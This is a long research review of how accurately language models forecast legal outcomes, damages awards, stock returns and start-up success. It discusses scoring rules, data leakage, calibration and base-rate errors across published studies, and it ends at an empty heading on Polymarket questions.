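*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that adding the pinball losses at the two ends of a range gives an interval score. For an 80% range, the score is a tenth of the range's width plus any distance by which the award falls outside it. The penalty for a range of 0 to 45 is 4.5 when the award is 20, but 359.5 when it is 400. Penalizing width stops a forecaster from scoring well simply by giving an enormous range. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a weighted version that combines several ranges and splits into penalties for width, overprediction and underprediction.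 That split is useful here because it separates a model whose estimates are too high from one whose ranges are only too wide.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the stated probability that the award will be at most *x*, and the second term is 1 if the award was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the award be at most *x*?" over every possible *x*. It is a proper scoring rule measured in dollars, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single figure.

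Always guessing 9 gives a CRPS of 47.4, the same as its absolute error. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual cases but gives the full distribution each time (a 30% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of 400, and so on) scores 40.4, and the improvement comes entirely from stating the uncertainty. Even so, nearly four-fifths of that 40.4 comes from amounts between 45 and 400, so size bands are still needed with CRPS.

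### How leakage flatters a model

All these scores measure forecasting only if the model has not been given part of the answer. Often it has, a problem researchers call leakage. In law, leakage comes mainly from the case description. Courts publish judgments but seldom the papers filed beforehand, so researchers usually take the facts from the judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding who should win. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argued that relatively few studies of "judgment prediction" predict future judgments. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) makes the related point that facts in the legal sense are usually settled only when the judge decides, and that the evidence, which the parties mostly gather before or early in the case, is a more realistic input.

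Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how well a program could predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunal claims from hints in the case summaries. A language model had written the summaries of the 33,158 claims under instructions to leave out the outcome, but human readers still found hints of it in a quarter of the test claims. A simple word-counting program trained only on 200 three-word phrases thought to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", scored 56 out of 100 on a measure that balances wins, losses and other outcomes. The program with all 5,000 phrases scored 62, and law PhD students given the same summaries scored about 51. The program's higher scores therefore don't show that it understood employment law better than the students did.

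When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the program, its score barely fell, to 61.6. They take this as evidence that judgments still contain legitimate information for prediction. That may be right, but a judge also chooses which facts to mention and how fully, and deleting phrases cannot undo that choice. The deletions may also have removed legitimate information. For example, the list included "unauthorised deduction from", which may simply name the type of claim, something a worker knows from the start. The safest input is the claim form, or an account that the claimant wrote before the case was decided.

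Leakage can also occur when a model has seen the outcomes in training. Stated training cutoffs are only approximate, so Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after them. Li and colleagues left out six months of questions, but set the boundary by the earliest cutoff among four Claude models. They counted questions resolved from 30 June 2025 as safe, even though they listed cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the models. The training data for those three could therefore include some of the answers. When several models share a test, the boundary should be based on the latest cutoff.

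The usual check for memorised answers compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check does not work, because a model's knowledge goes stale after the cutoff and its scores fall even without memorisation. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised, and four of the five still did significantly better on those that resolved earlier. They suggest looking for a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff, since scores should decline gradually without memorisation, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended too early to include the answers.

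Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a language model seem considerably better at forecasting than it is. In Zhang and Stadie's model, this leakage moves the probability a fraction *w* of the way from the forecast without leakage to the true outcome, which removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the Brier penalty. Suppose the forecast without leakage gives a plaintiff a 20% chance and the plaintiff wins, for a penalty of 0.64. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60%, cuts the penalty by three-quarters, to 0.16. The gain is greatest for outcomes that were both surprising and widely reported, such as record verdicts.

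Search tools can also leak information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines restricted to past dates still return pages that were updated later, and may rank old pages by what has since become important. A model with search access should therefore use a stored collection of documents from the right period.

Whether the amount claimed counts as leakage is more debatable. When Pu and colleagues let two AI agents see the sums requested and the court's reasoning on compensation, the agents went from almost never recognising a zero award to almost always doing so. The reasoning is plainly leakage because the court writes it with the decision, but the request is less clearly so because applicants know what they asked for. Still, taking a percentage off the request does not show that a model can value a claim, and most people who consult a chatbot have not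 yet made one. Researchers should run the test with and without the request and report the results separately.

### A proposed test of the outlier explanation

A fair test would show whether models overestimate claims, but not why. To find out whether press coverage of outliers is responsible, researchers could compare types of case that pay similar amounts but receive different coverage. Nobody appears to have done this.

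The researchers would begin with court or insurance records and divide claims into perhaps 50 groups by type, injury and place. For each group they would calculate the success rate, the median and the 90% quantile. They would then search news archives for the same groups and record the number of articles and the median award reported. The useful comparisons are between groups with similar real results but very different reported ones. The researchers would need to match groups on more than the median, because very large awards attract coverage. A heavily covered group may therefore have a heavier tail, and a model would be right to give it a higher mean or 90% quantile.

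Next they would ask several models for the success rate, median and 90% quantile in each group, without describing any particular case. This measures the base rate a model believes. In separate conversations they would give the models short accounts of ordinary claims, written in the same style for every group, to see whether the details push the estimates up further. The analysis could be as simple as

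log(estimated median) = *a* + *b* log(real median) + *c* log(reported median)

If models' estimates reflect the real figures, *b* should be close to 1 and *c* close to 0, whereas *c* should be clearly positive if the estimates reflect press reports. Suppose two groups have the same real median of $30,000 but reported medians of $40,000 and $400,000. With *c* at 0.3, a model's estimate for the second group would be about twice its estimate for the first. If estimates were just as inflated for types of case that newspapers ignore, that would be evidence against press coverage as the explanation, and researchers should look instead at arithmetic, flattery or the way models add up harms.

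Coverage could also improve estimates, because widely discussed types of case attract official statistics and careful commentary as well as headlines. Scoring must therefore record whether estimates are too high or too low. The claims used in the test should be recent and unreported, or a model might score well on heavily covered types of case because its training data included famous verdicts.

A positive result would still be a correlation. Newspapers may prefer cases with sympathetic victims, and a model might overvalue those cases for the same reason even if it had never been trained on news coverage. An experiment could test whether the coverage itself has an effect. Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by planting leaked answers in one of two otherwise matching models. Researchers could similarly train one copy of a model on articles about record verdicts and another on the same number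 of articles about ordinary results from the same courts, then ask both what a typical claim pays. A higher answer from the first copy would show that such coverage can distort a model's estimate of the base rate, though the effect might be smaller in a commercial model, which is trained on far more text.

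## Forecasts tested on court decisions and awards

The best evidence on damages estimates comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that governments have violated basic rights. When the Court finds a violation, it can order the government to pay the applicant for distress and other non-financial harm. No formula or published scale fixes the amount. Pu and colleagues collected 14,575 of these judgments and tested how closely simple rules, trained programs and general-purpose language models could predict the awards.

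### The human rights awards

The trained programs learned from judgments up to July 2019, and every method predicted 2,897 awards from December 2021 to March 2026. The methods received the facts of each case, the rights violated, and details such as the country and year, but not the sums requested or the Court's reasoning on compensation. The Court had found a violation in every case, so the test covers the amount awarded in successful cases, not the chance of success.

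The median award in the test cases was €3,400 and the mean was €11,713. A third of the cases paid nothing, and the largest award was €1.6 million. Always guessing €3,200, the median of the training cases, gave an average error of €11,006. The most accurate of the trained programs was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its average error was €9,881, only 10% lower, so the facts of a case seem to help little in predicting the award, at least with the methods tested.

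The language models had no special training for the task, and most did worse than the constant guess. The table shows their average error in euros for three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Asked only for a figure | Told to reason in steps | Steps plus up to five earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25,438 | 16,266 | 22,051 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 16,400 | 19,080 | 24,141 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22,235 | 12,905 | not tested |
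| Qwen3.5-9B | 16,598 | 10,782 | 14,867 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15,678 | 16,748 | 11,674 |

Only Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, beat the constant guess. It did so when it reasoned in steps, and the margin was small enough to be due to chance. Two agents that could look up legal guidance and figures from earlier awards also failed to beat the constant guess. Long documents were part of the difficulty. When a short list of key details replaced the facts, which averaged about 1,900 words, GPT-5.4's error with step-by-step reasoning fell to €14,384, still well above the constant guess's error.

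Pu and colleagues ran most of these setups only once, and stronger models have since appeared. But most of the test judgments were public before GPT-5.4 came out, so its training data may have included some of the answers.

### The direction of the errors

An average error does not usually show whether forecasts are too high or too low, but GPT-5.4's was large enough to settle the question. Someone who always guesses zero has an average error equal to the average award, €11,713. Since neither a forecast nor an award can be negative, the gap between them cannot be larger than their sum, and so

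average error ≤ average forecast + average award.

When asked only for a figure, GPT-5.4 had an average error of €25,438. The average award was €11,713, so the average forecast must have been at least €25,438 − €11,713 = €13,725, which is 17% above the average award. It must have been higher still, because it would equal €13,725 only if either the forecast or the award were zero in every case, and GPT-5.4 almost never forecast zero. Comparing averages is also a lenient test, because a forecaster who predicted the mean award in every case would pass it while overestimating most awards.

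The same calculation is inconclusive for GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning, because its average error was smaller. However, about 145 of its forecasts, or one in twenty, missed by €72,000 or more. A forecast can be too low by that much only if the award was at least €72,000, and fewer than 100 of the test awards were that large, so at least 45 of these forecasts must have been too high.

Cases with no award give the most direct measure, because the error equals the forecast. The table shows the average error in euros, grouped by the size of the actual award, for CatBoost, Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning, and an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7.

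| Actual award | Cases | CatBoost | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniMax agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 953 | 3,089 | 6,597 | 21,977 |
| Up to €10,000 | 1,333 | 2,401 | 3,713 | 6,345 |
| €10,000 to €50,000 | 493 | 15,486 | 13,404 | 13,121 |
| Over €50,000 | 118 | 125,816 | 113,482 | 102,854 |

For cases in which the Court awarded nothing, the MiniMax agent forecast an average of €21,977. That was seven times CatBoost's average forecast for the same cases and almost twice the average award in the whole test. These cases account for 93% of the difference between the two methods' overall errors. In cases where the Court awarded money, the agent's average error was only about 5% larger than CatBoost's.

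### Why the forecasts were too high

GPT-5.4 had the same weakness. When asked only for a figure, it correctly predicted about three of the 953 zero awards. But when the Court did award money, GPT-5.4's figure was within 50% of the award more than half the time, compared with at most a quarter of the time for CatBoost. CatBoost was trained on data in which 22% of cases ended with no award, which probably led it to give low figures that were never far from zero but seldom close to the amount the Court awarded when it did award money.

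GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have estimated the size of the Court's awards fairly well, but not how often the Court awards nothing. That mistake alone can nearly double an estimate, since the median award was €6,500 among cases that received one and €3,400 among all cases.

The design of the test explains part of this. In 36% of the zero-award cases in the full collection, the applicant had not claimed this kind of compensation, a fact that Pu and colleagues withheld from the models. Someone who asks a chatbot what a claim is worth presumably intends to make one, so errors on those cases would matter less in practice. In another 58%, the Court held that its finding of a violation was compensation enough. An applicant can't know that in advance, but a good forecaster would allow for how often it happens. The step-by-step prompt may have made this harder, because it told models to consider that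 the award might be zero but forbade them to rely on how common zero awards were in the dataset.

Zero awards were hard to identify with any method. On the measure Pu and colleagues used, even the best method did little better than predicting zero every time. When asked only for a figure, GPT-OSS-20B forecast zero in many cases, but only about a third of those forecasts were right, which is no better than choosing cases at random.

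The number of applicants explains some of the largest errors. Qwen3.5-Plus's forecast of €1.5 million for the case with 195 applicants added €515 to its average error over all 2,897 cases. Nearly half of the test cases had more than one applicant, compared with a quarter of the training cases. The step-by-step prompt included an instruction not to multiply by the number of applicants, which may be one reason GPT-5.4's average error fell by €9,000. But the prompt changed several things at once, and Qwen3.5-Plus did worse with it.

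Both problems probably combine in the cases against Russia, which make up a quarter of the test. The Court awarded nothing in more than half of these cases, and nearly three-quarters had several applicants, so a model that multiplied an ordinary award by the number of applicants would often forecast a large sum when the correct figure was zero. The MiniMax agent's average error in these cases was €40,015, against €18,585 for CatBoost, and they account for about four-fifths of the overall difference between the two. In the cases against Ukraine, where the Court awarded nothing in only 19%, the agent did slightly better than CatBoost.

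For awards above €50,000, all three methods in the table were off by more than €100,000 on average. These cases make up only 4% of the test but account for half of CatBoost's total error. Many of the forecasts for them were probably too low. A model could easily overestimate what most applicants receive and still underestimate the few large awards.

These results don't show that press coverage raised the forecasts. A model trained mostly on reports of successful claims might predict that every winner gets paid, but so might one that reasoned from first principles that a violation deserves compensation. GPT-5.4 also did fairly well when the Court made an award, which counts against the idea that famous verdicts had distorted its estimates of normal amounts. Such distortion may be more likely for American jury awards, which are more often large enough to make the news.

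### Why earlier cases did not reliably help

Pu and colleagues tested whether seeing awards from similar cases helps a model, as it should if the model lacks the base rate. They added up to five earlier judgments, with their awards and the Court's reasons, to the step-by-step prompt. GPT-OSS-20B's average error fell by 30%, but GPT-5.4's rose by more than a third, and both Qwen models that received the examples also did worse.

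The choice of examples may partly explain the increase in error. Each set contained the most similar cases that had received an award and, where possible, one that had not. At most one case in a full set of five therefore had no award, compared with one in three cases in the test. This unintentionally reproduced reporting selection on a small scale inside the prompt. Most of the increase in GPT-5.4's error seems to have come from a minority of very bad forecasts, because its median error rose only from €5,000 to €5,500.

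A simpler use of earlier cases worked better. A search program found the 20 most similar earlier judgments and used their median award as its forecast. The average error was €10,177, which was smaller than that of any language model in the first table and statistically indistinguishable from CatBoost's. The program did not favour cases with awards, so zeros could appear among the 20 as often as they occurred in similar cases. If seven of the 20 cases ended with no award, for example, the median would fall between the third and fourth smallest of the 13 awards. Using the median also meant that a single extreme award had little effect on the forecast.

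*DRAssist* (2025) describes an earlier study of legal predictions with a similar result. Search results made the language models more accurate, but the search system alone could predict better than a language model using its results. Someone using a chatbot with a search tool might therefore benefit from asking for a list of comparable cases, including those that paid nothing, and using the median amount instead of the chatbot's own estimate.

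### A forecaster built on similar cases

Lera and colleagues used past outcomes to forecast American civil cases. They had a language model extract details from each court filing, then trained decision trees on 98 features of each case. After every filing, the program estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record at that point. They trained it on the earliest 80% of their cases and tested it on the rest.

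The outcome the program rated most likely was correct for 61% of filings. Always answering "settlement", the most common outcome in the test cases, would have been correct for 45%. When the program gave an outcome more than 90% probability, it was right 97% of the time for wins and 95% for losses, but it gave probabilities that high for only about one filing in twenty. Its predictions of a win were right 77% of the time, but it predicted a win for only 40% of the filings in cases that plaintiffs went on to win.

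The five most influential features all measured how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases. But a version of the program that used only basic details, such as the area of law, the court, the type of parties and the stage of the case, was still right 58% of the time. The closer comparison added only three percentage points.

Those three points came mainly from fairly clear cases. Lera and colleagues sorted the filings into fifteen groups by how uncertain the full version's forecast was. In the most predictable group, when the two versions disagreed, the full one was right 90% of the time and the basic one 2%. In the least predictable group, the basic version did slightly better.

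Forecasts also did not become more certain as documents accumulated, once Lera and colleagues accounted for how long each case lasted. A chatbot's forecast in a difficult case may therefore deserve no more confidence after it has read the whole file than after it has read only the complaint.

These results show that useful forecasts are possible, and injury and other tort cases were the most predictable. Lera and colleagues did not test a chatbot, so the results do not show how one would do on the same cases. Their program forecast how cases would end, not how much plaintiffs would receive, and it relied on court filings that do not exist when an injured person first asks for advice.

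### Forecasts that leaned towards losing

In one large test, language models predicted too few wins for injured workers, though one might expect a model that had learned mainly from reports of successful claims to predict too many. Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers’ Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, gave eight older models, including GPT-3.5 and o4-mini, thousands of workplace injury disputes that a North Carolina state commission had decided. The models had to predict whether the worker had won each one.

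For 6,103 disputes, the models saw only the list of issues the commission had to resolve. Workers won 63% of them. The models were right 51% of the time on average, so always predicting a win would have been more accurate. They predicted a win in only about 35% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most extreme, identifying fewer than 4% of the wins.

This is the opposite of the optimism that news coverage might produce, but it is little evidence of what probabilities the models would have given. They had to answer 1 or 0, so a model that gave every worker a 45% chance of winning would have predicted a loss every time.

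The wording of the prompt could also reverse the result. On a subset of 1,221 disputes, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted a win in about 2% of cases when the prompt explained only how to report a loss, and in 99% when the prompt contained the sentence "The plaintiff won the case." Ordinary users are unlikely to write anything so blunt, but a hopeful account of a claim might also make a model more likely to predict a win.

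Manathunga and Doan trained simple programs on past disputes. Given the same lists of issues, the programs were right about 66% of the time, barely better than always predicting a win. The issues evidently contain little information about who will win, so a forecaster should stay close to the base rate. The language models had no examples from which to learn that rate, and their answers did not match it.

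Their accuracy rose to 84% when they read the commission's findings of fact, though they still predicted too few wins. But those findings come from the same document as the decision, so leakage may explain much of the improvement.

### Supreme Court forecasts

Researchers have studied legal forecasting most closely at the US Supreme Court, where the base rate is easy to find. According to Feldman (2026), the Court has historically ruled for the petitioner, the side that asked it to hear the case, at least 66% of the time. Always predicting a win for the petitioner would therefore be right in about two-thirds of cases. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) presented a statistical model that correctly identified 69.7% of outcomes from 1953 to 2013, using only information available before each decision. That is at most 3.7 percentage points better than always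 picking the petitioner, although the two figures may not cover the same years.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, got better results with a newer program, a language model trained on fifteen years of Supreme Court material to learn the sitting justices' preferences. For the term that began in October 2024, it correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes and 74% of individual votes. The Court decides only about 60 argued cases in a term, so luck could have raised or lowered the 82% figure by several points.

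In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four publicly available models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) forecast every argued case from the following term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that conventional measures overstated the models' performance.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested even newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models assessed the facts of each case and predicted whether the Court had found a violation, and their predictions were compared with those of a baseline that used only word frequencies. Pu and colleagues tested predictions of awards, which the Court considers only after finding a violation, so Saka's study cannot show whether the newer models would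 still overestimate awards.

A model that applies the law correctly can also be poor at predicting what judges will do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The relevant precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed varied between versions of the case. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, which was legally irrelevant, and most of the other models they tried did much the same. The human judges gave the precedent less weight and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. A chatbot that answers "Will I win?" by working out who should win may therefore predict the wrong outcome, because judges and juries do not always decide as the law directs.

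### Confidence and prominent cases

Few of these tests asked language models how sure they were. The most detailed evidence on their confidence about legal questions is now old and concerns past cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion or whether a case existed. On questions with answers they could check, GPT-4 gave false information 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

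Dahl and colleagues then compared the models' confidence with how often their answers were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate but only the third best calibrated.

The models' mistakes fit the concern about reporting selection. All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from federal trial courts, where far more people have their cases heard. Within the Supreme Court, three of the models answered much more reliably about roughly the most prominent tenth of cases, which Dahl and colleagues identified by how other cases cite them. When asked who wrote an opinion, the models named a few justices far too often, including some of the most famous. Llama 2, for instance, too often named Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion.

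In these results, the models were more accurate on prominent cases and tended to give a few familiar names when uncertain. This does not show that a model would rely on a famous verdict when asked to value a claim, and current models may behave differently.

### The missing test of American awards

No published study appears to have checked language models' estimates of US jury awards or settlements against the actual amounts, which are what an American with an injury claim most needs to know. Pu and colleagues cite work from 2017 on valuing cases from US jury verdicts, but it predates chatbots built on large language models.

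A test of this kind would have to compare each estimate with awards in the same state. *Quantifying Social Inflation in Liability Insurance with Advanced Statistical Methods* (2026) analysed the amounts that winning plaintiffs received, accounting for injury type and other case features. The median in New York was about four times the median in low-award states such as Texas and Ohio. Suppose that similar plaintiffs typically receive $30,000 in Ohio and $120,000 in New York. A model that answers $60,000 for both states would give double the typical award in Ohio and half the typical award in New York. If researchers pooled the two states and looked only at the typical ratio of estimate to award, these errors would cancel and the model would appear unbiased.

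## Forecasts tested on returns, start-ups and prediction markets

Language models' investment forecasts are much easier to test than their estimates of jury awards. Share prices are public, so researchers can check a forecast of next month's return within weeks.

### Stock returns

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) picked 100 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and 100 US stocks in each month, spread evenly across company sizes. For each stock, they showed GPT-4o between five and ten years of monthly returns without naming the company. They then asked it for the return it expected the following month, a low figure with a one-in-ten chance of a worse result, and a high figure with a one-in-ten chance of a better one.

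GPT-4o forecast an average monthly return of 2.2%. The past returns it was given averaged 1.4%, and the stocks went on to return 1.15%. Compounded over a year, $10,000 would grow to about $12,980 at 2.2% a month and $11,470 at 1.15%.

Part of the gap arose because fewer than one in 200 of GPT-4o's forecasts were below zero, although some of the stocks had lost money on average over the period shown. Forecasting so few losses is reasonable in itself, since investors would hardly buy a stock they expected to fall. But the median forecast was also higher than the median historical average, so the optimism was not confined to stocks with poor records.

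GPT-4o was too optimistic about the expected return, but it underestimated how high returns could be in a good month. Its high figure was below the 90% quantile of the returns it saw, though it should have been above if reports of spectacular gains had taught the model that very good months are common. Its low figure was also below the matching 10% quantile. The range between the two figures averaged 23.4 percentage points, compared with 25.5 in the data, so the high figure must have been more than two points too low on average.

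It seems more likely that GPT-4o set its central estimate too high than that it expected rare, very large gains. Gains that came in fewer than one month in ten could raise the expected return without changing the 90% quantile, but a gain that came one month in a hundred would have to add 80 points to that month's return to raise the average by 0.8 points.

One result does suggest that good months strongly influenced the expected return. Chen and colleagues compared nine quantiles of past returns, from 10% to 90%, and found that across stocks the expected return depended most on the 90% quantile. Some of this is natural, because the 90% quantile also stands in for most of the months above it, and those months affect any average.

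GPT-4o's ranges were fairly well calibrated. They were meant to contain 80% of the outcomes and contained 76.9%, while ranges taken directly from the past returns contained 79.0%. In an earlier survey, company executives' 80% ranges for the whole market contained only 36% of outcomes. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o, because it was given the past returns and could have derived good ranges from them.

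### Recent winners

The same researchers asked GPT-4o to rank ten stocks by their likely return over the next week, given the past twelve weeks of returns. People had ranked the same stocks in online contests in 2016 and 2017. Weekly returns tend to reverse slightly, so a stock that has just done well is a little more likely to do badly next. GPT-4o instead put recent winners near the top, and the stocks it ranked highly tended to do worse. It gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before. People made a similar mistake but relied less heavily on the latest week.

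In Bini and colleagues' chart experiment, GPT-4o also overestimated how strongly each value depended on the one before. When asked, it could summarize the research on reversals and list the biases that lead investors to chase recent winners, but it did not apply this general knowledge. That looks more like neglect than a distorted belief. Telling it that it was a sophisticated hedge fund investor made almost no difference.

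Later work supports both findings. In a revised version of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) again found that forecasts were too optimistic but understated extreme gains, and that the tendency to extend recent trends was hard to remove. According to a summary of a talk by Green, published by Princeton (2026), changes to the prompt reduced that tendency only modestly. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that a language model relied on recent returns to forecast the next month's.

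According to the summary of Green's talk, 57% of investors use AI to research stocks, and about a third of those use it to make the final decision to buy or sell. This bias matters most when, for example, someone asks a chatbot about a stock because it has just gone up.

### Are current models still optimistic?

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3. All three predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of cases, but only 51% of the returns were positive. The paper calls this optimism, although these figures alone do not establish it. Suppose every stock has an expected return of 1% but a nearly even chance of falling. A forecaster who knew the expected return would predict a 1% gain every time, and about half the stocks would fall. Measuring optimism requires comparing the average forecast with the average return, as Chen and colleagues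 did.

The paper also criticizes the models for forecasting changes that were too small. The typical forecast was about 0.4 times the size of the actual return. But most of a stock's movement is unpredictable, so a good forecast should usually be much smaller than the return that follows. If a stock is equally likely to gain 9% or lose 7%, the best estimate of its return is 1%. The small forecasts are therefore not clearly an error, and they are not evidence that the models predicted spectacular gains.

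The models still did not forecast well. In the last of three test periods, a simple rule based on recent price trends scored 42 on the paper's scale, compared with 39 for GPT-5.6, 36 for Claude Fable 5 and 28 for GLM-5.3.

*OptimismBench* (2026) provides more general evidence from 16 models tested on 60 pairs of scenarios worded in opposite directions. Such pairs can show whether a model tends to give higher probabilities to good outcomes than to bad ones. Fourteen models were optimistic, with Mistral Large scoring +12.2. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet were pessimistic, at −5.1 and −7.7, but its smaller model Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

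A model's optimism may depend on the text it was first trained on, but it evidently also depends on how its developer then trained it to act as an assistant. In *OptimismBench*, this second stage increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models and reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models. Users cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every chatbot's estimate, because some models are biased towards pessimism.

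### Start-ups when the model knows the rate

Start-ups are more like long-shot legal claims, since most fail and a few succeed enormously. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches featured on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products and others vote on them. Of these, 528 (0.78%) led to a Series A round within 18 months. A Series A is usually a company's first large investment from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies.

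They then tested three of Google's Gemini models on 6,753 of these launches. For each launch, they gave the models 11 facts, such as the number of votes and the size of the team, but no name or description. They also included in the prompt the fact that 0.78% of launches raise a Series A.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Funded launches among its 50 highest forecasts | Chance of ranking a funded launch above an unfunded one |
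|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 6 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | 2 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3 | 70% |
| Simple statistical model | not reported | 5 | 83% |

All three Gemini models had average forecasts close to the stated rate, two of them below it. Their rankings were better than chance, since 50 launches picked at random would usually include at most one that raised a Series A. But over the whole list, their rankings were clearly worse than those of logistic regression, a simple statistical method trained on past launches. The test included only 53 funded launches, so the differences in the top 50 could easily be luck.

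The true funding rate is probably higher than 0.78%, because Ihlamur and colleagues counted a launch as funded only if its web address matched a company in Crunchbase, a database of company funding. About 80% of the launches with working websites had no match. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average forecast of 1.3% may therefore be less of an overestimate than it seems.

As in the experiment with "Jason", the models used a stated base rate when the details of the case were dull. This does not show whether Gemini knew how rarely start-ups raise money, because every prompt supplied the rate. Gemini might also stop using the rate if a founder described the company in glowing terms, as GPT-4o largely did when Jason's description was vivid.

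Even a correct base rate depends on the reference class. In *PHBench*, 1.29% of products launched in 2020 went on to raise a Series A, compared with 0.50% of those launched in 2022, after investment had slumped. Among products tagged as programming interfaces, the rate was 2.98%. A founder of such a product who relied on the overall rate of 0.78% could underestimate the chance of raising a Series A by a factor of almost four.

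### Start-ups when the test changes the rate

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder prediction, whether a founder's company would become one of the rare great successes. A company counted as a success if it raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on a stock exchange at a value above that. Nine models made predictions from anonymous summaries of 9,000 founders' education and careers. About 1.9% of such founders succeed, but the researchers raised the rate to 9% in the test to have enough successes to study.

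GPT-4o did best on the test's main score. When it predicted success, it was right 29% of the time (its precision), and it found 16% of the successful founders. These results imply that it also predicted success for about 3.9% of the founders who failed.

If 190 of 10,000 founders succeed and GPT-4o's error rates stay the same, it will pick about 31 of the successes and about 383 of the 9,810 failures. Only 31 of its 414 picks will succeed, a precision of about 7%. Correcting the odds for the changed base rate gives the same answer.

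An investor who read the 29% figure and backed GPT-4o's picks would expect four times as many successes as actually occurred. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues warn that precision does not scale in proportion to the success rate. The true figure could well be below 7%, because their definitions appear to leave out companies that did moderately well, such as those sold for $50 million. The founders of such companies may be harder to distinguish from highly successful founders than those who failed outright.

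A precision of 7% would still be useful to an investor, because choosing at random gives 1.9% and leading venture capital firms achieve 5.6%, according to *VCBench*. The comparison with these firms is rough, since they can back only the founders who approach them and accept their money. But a founder whom GPT-4o picked as a likely success would have about a 93% chance of not meeting this definition of success.

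The models differed widely in how often they predicted success, as the table shows for four of them. The table's second and last columns are calculated from each model's published precision and the share of successes it found.

| Model | Founders it called successful | Precision in the test | Precision if 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 54% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 17% | 4% |
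| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 13% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for almost half the founders, although only 9% succeeded even in the enriched sample. GPT-5 predicted success for fewer than 1%, which suggests that stories about famous founders do not make every model expect success. As in the workers' compensation test, however, yes-or-no answers do not show what probabilities the models would have given.

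### Averages the models are unlikely to have read

The models judged individual cases in both start-up tests. *OpenEstimate* tested how well models could estimate figures for the reference class itself, using the unpublished group averages described earlier. The researchers compared each estimate with one a person could make from a few real examples in the group.

Across the whole test, which covered health, salaries and company finance, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five randomly chosen examples, such as an estimate of a group's average funding from five of its companies.

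The results for company finance, which came from the PitchBook database, were unusual because OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true average than the examples did about half the time, whether there were five examples or thirty. For salaries, o4-mini was closer in 37% of comparisons with five examples but only 9% with thirty.

The heavy tail of company funding probably explains the difference. An average of thirty salaries is much more reliable than an average of five, but one enormous company can account for much of a group's total start-up funding, and a sample of thirty may easily miss it. So o4-mini's record on PitchBook reflects the difficulty of the problem at least as much as the model's knowledge.

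The models also understated their uncertainty in this part of the test. If a model describes its uncertainty with a bell curve and is calibrated, 80% of the true values should lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of its estimate. For PitchBook, even for the best models, the range had to extend to about three standard deviations to include 80% of the true values. The true values fell too often in both the lowest and the highest quarter of the models' distributions, so the models made large errors in both directions.

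Overestimates were common in all three subjects. That weakens the case for press coverage as the main cause, because newspapers do not report record cholesterol levels the way they report record funding rounds. A more general tendency must explain at least some of the overestimates.

When the researchers updated o4-mini's estimate with data from five real companies, the result was more accurate in 70% of cases than an estimate based on those companies alone. With thirty companies, the figure rose to 82%. An investor who has found a handful of comparable companies can therefore gain something from a model's estimate, but should use it alongside the data, not as a replacement. The researchers also tried different prompts and settings, but these made little difference.

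### Polymarket questions

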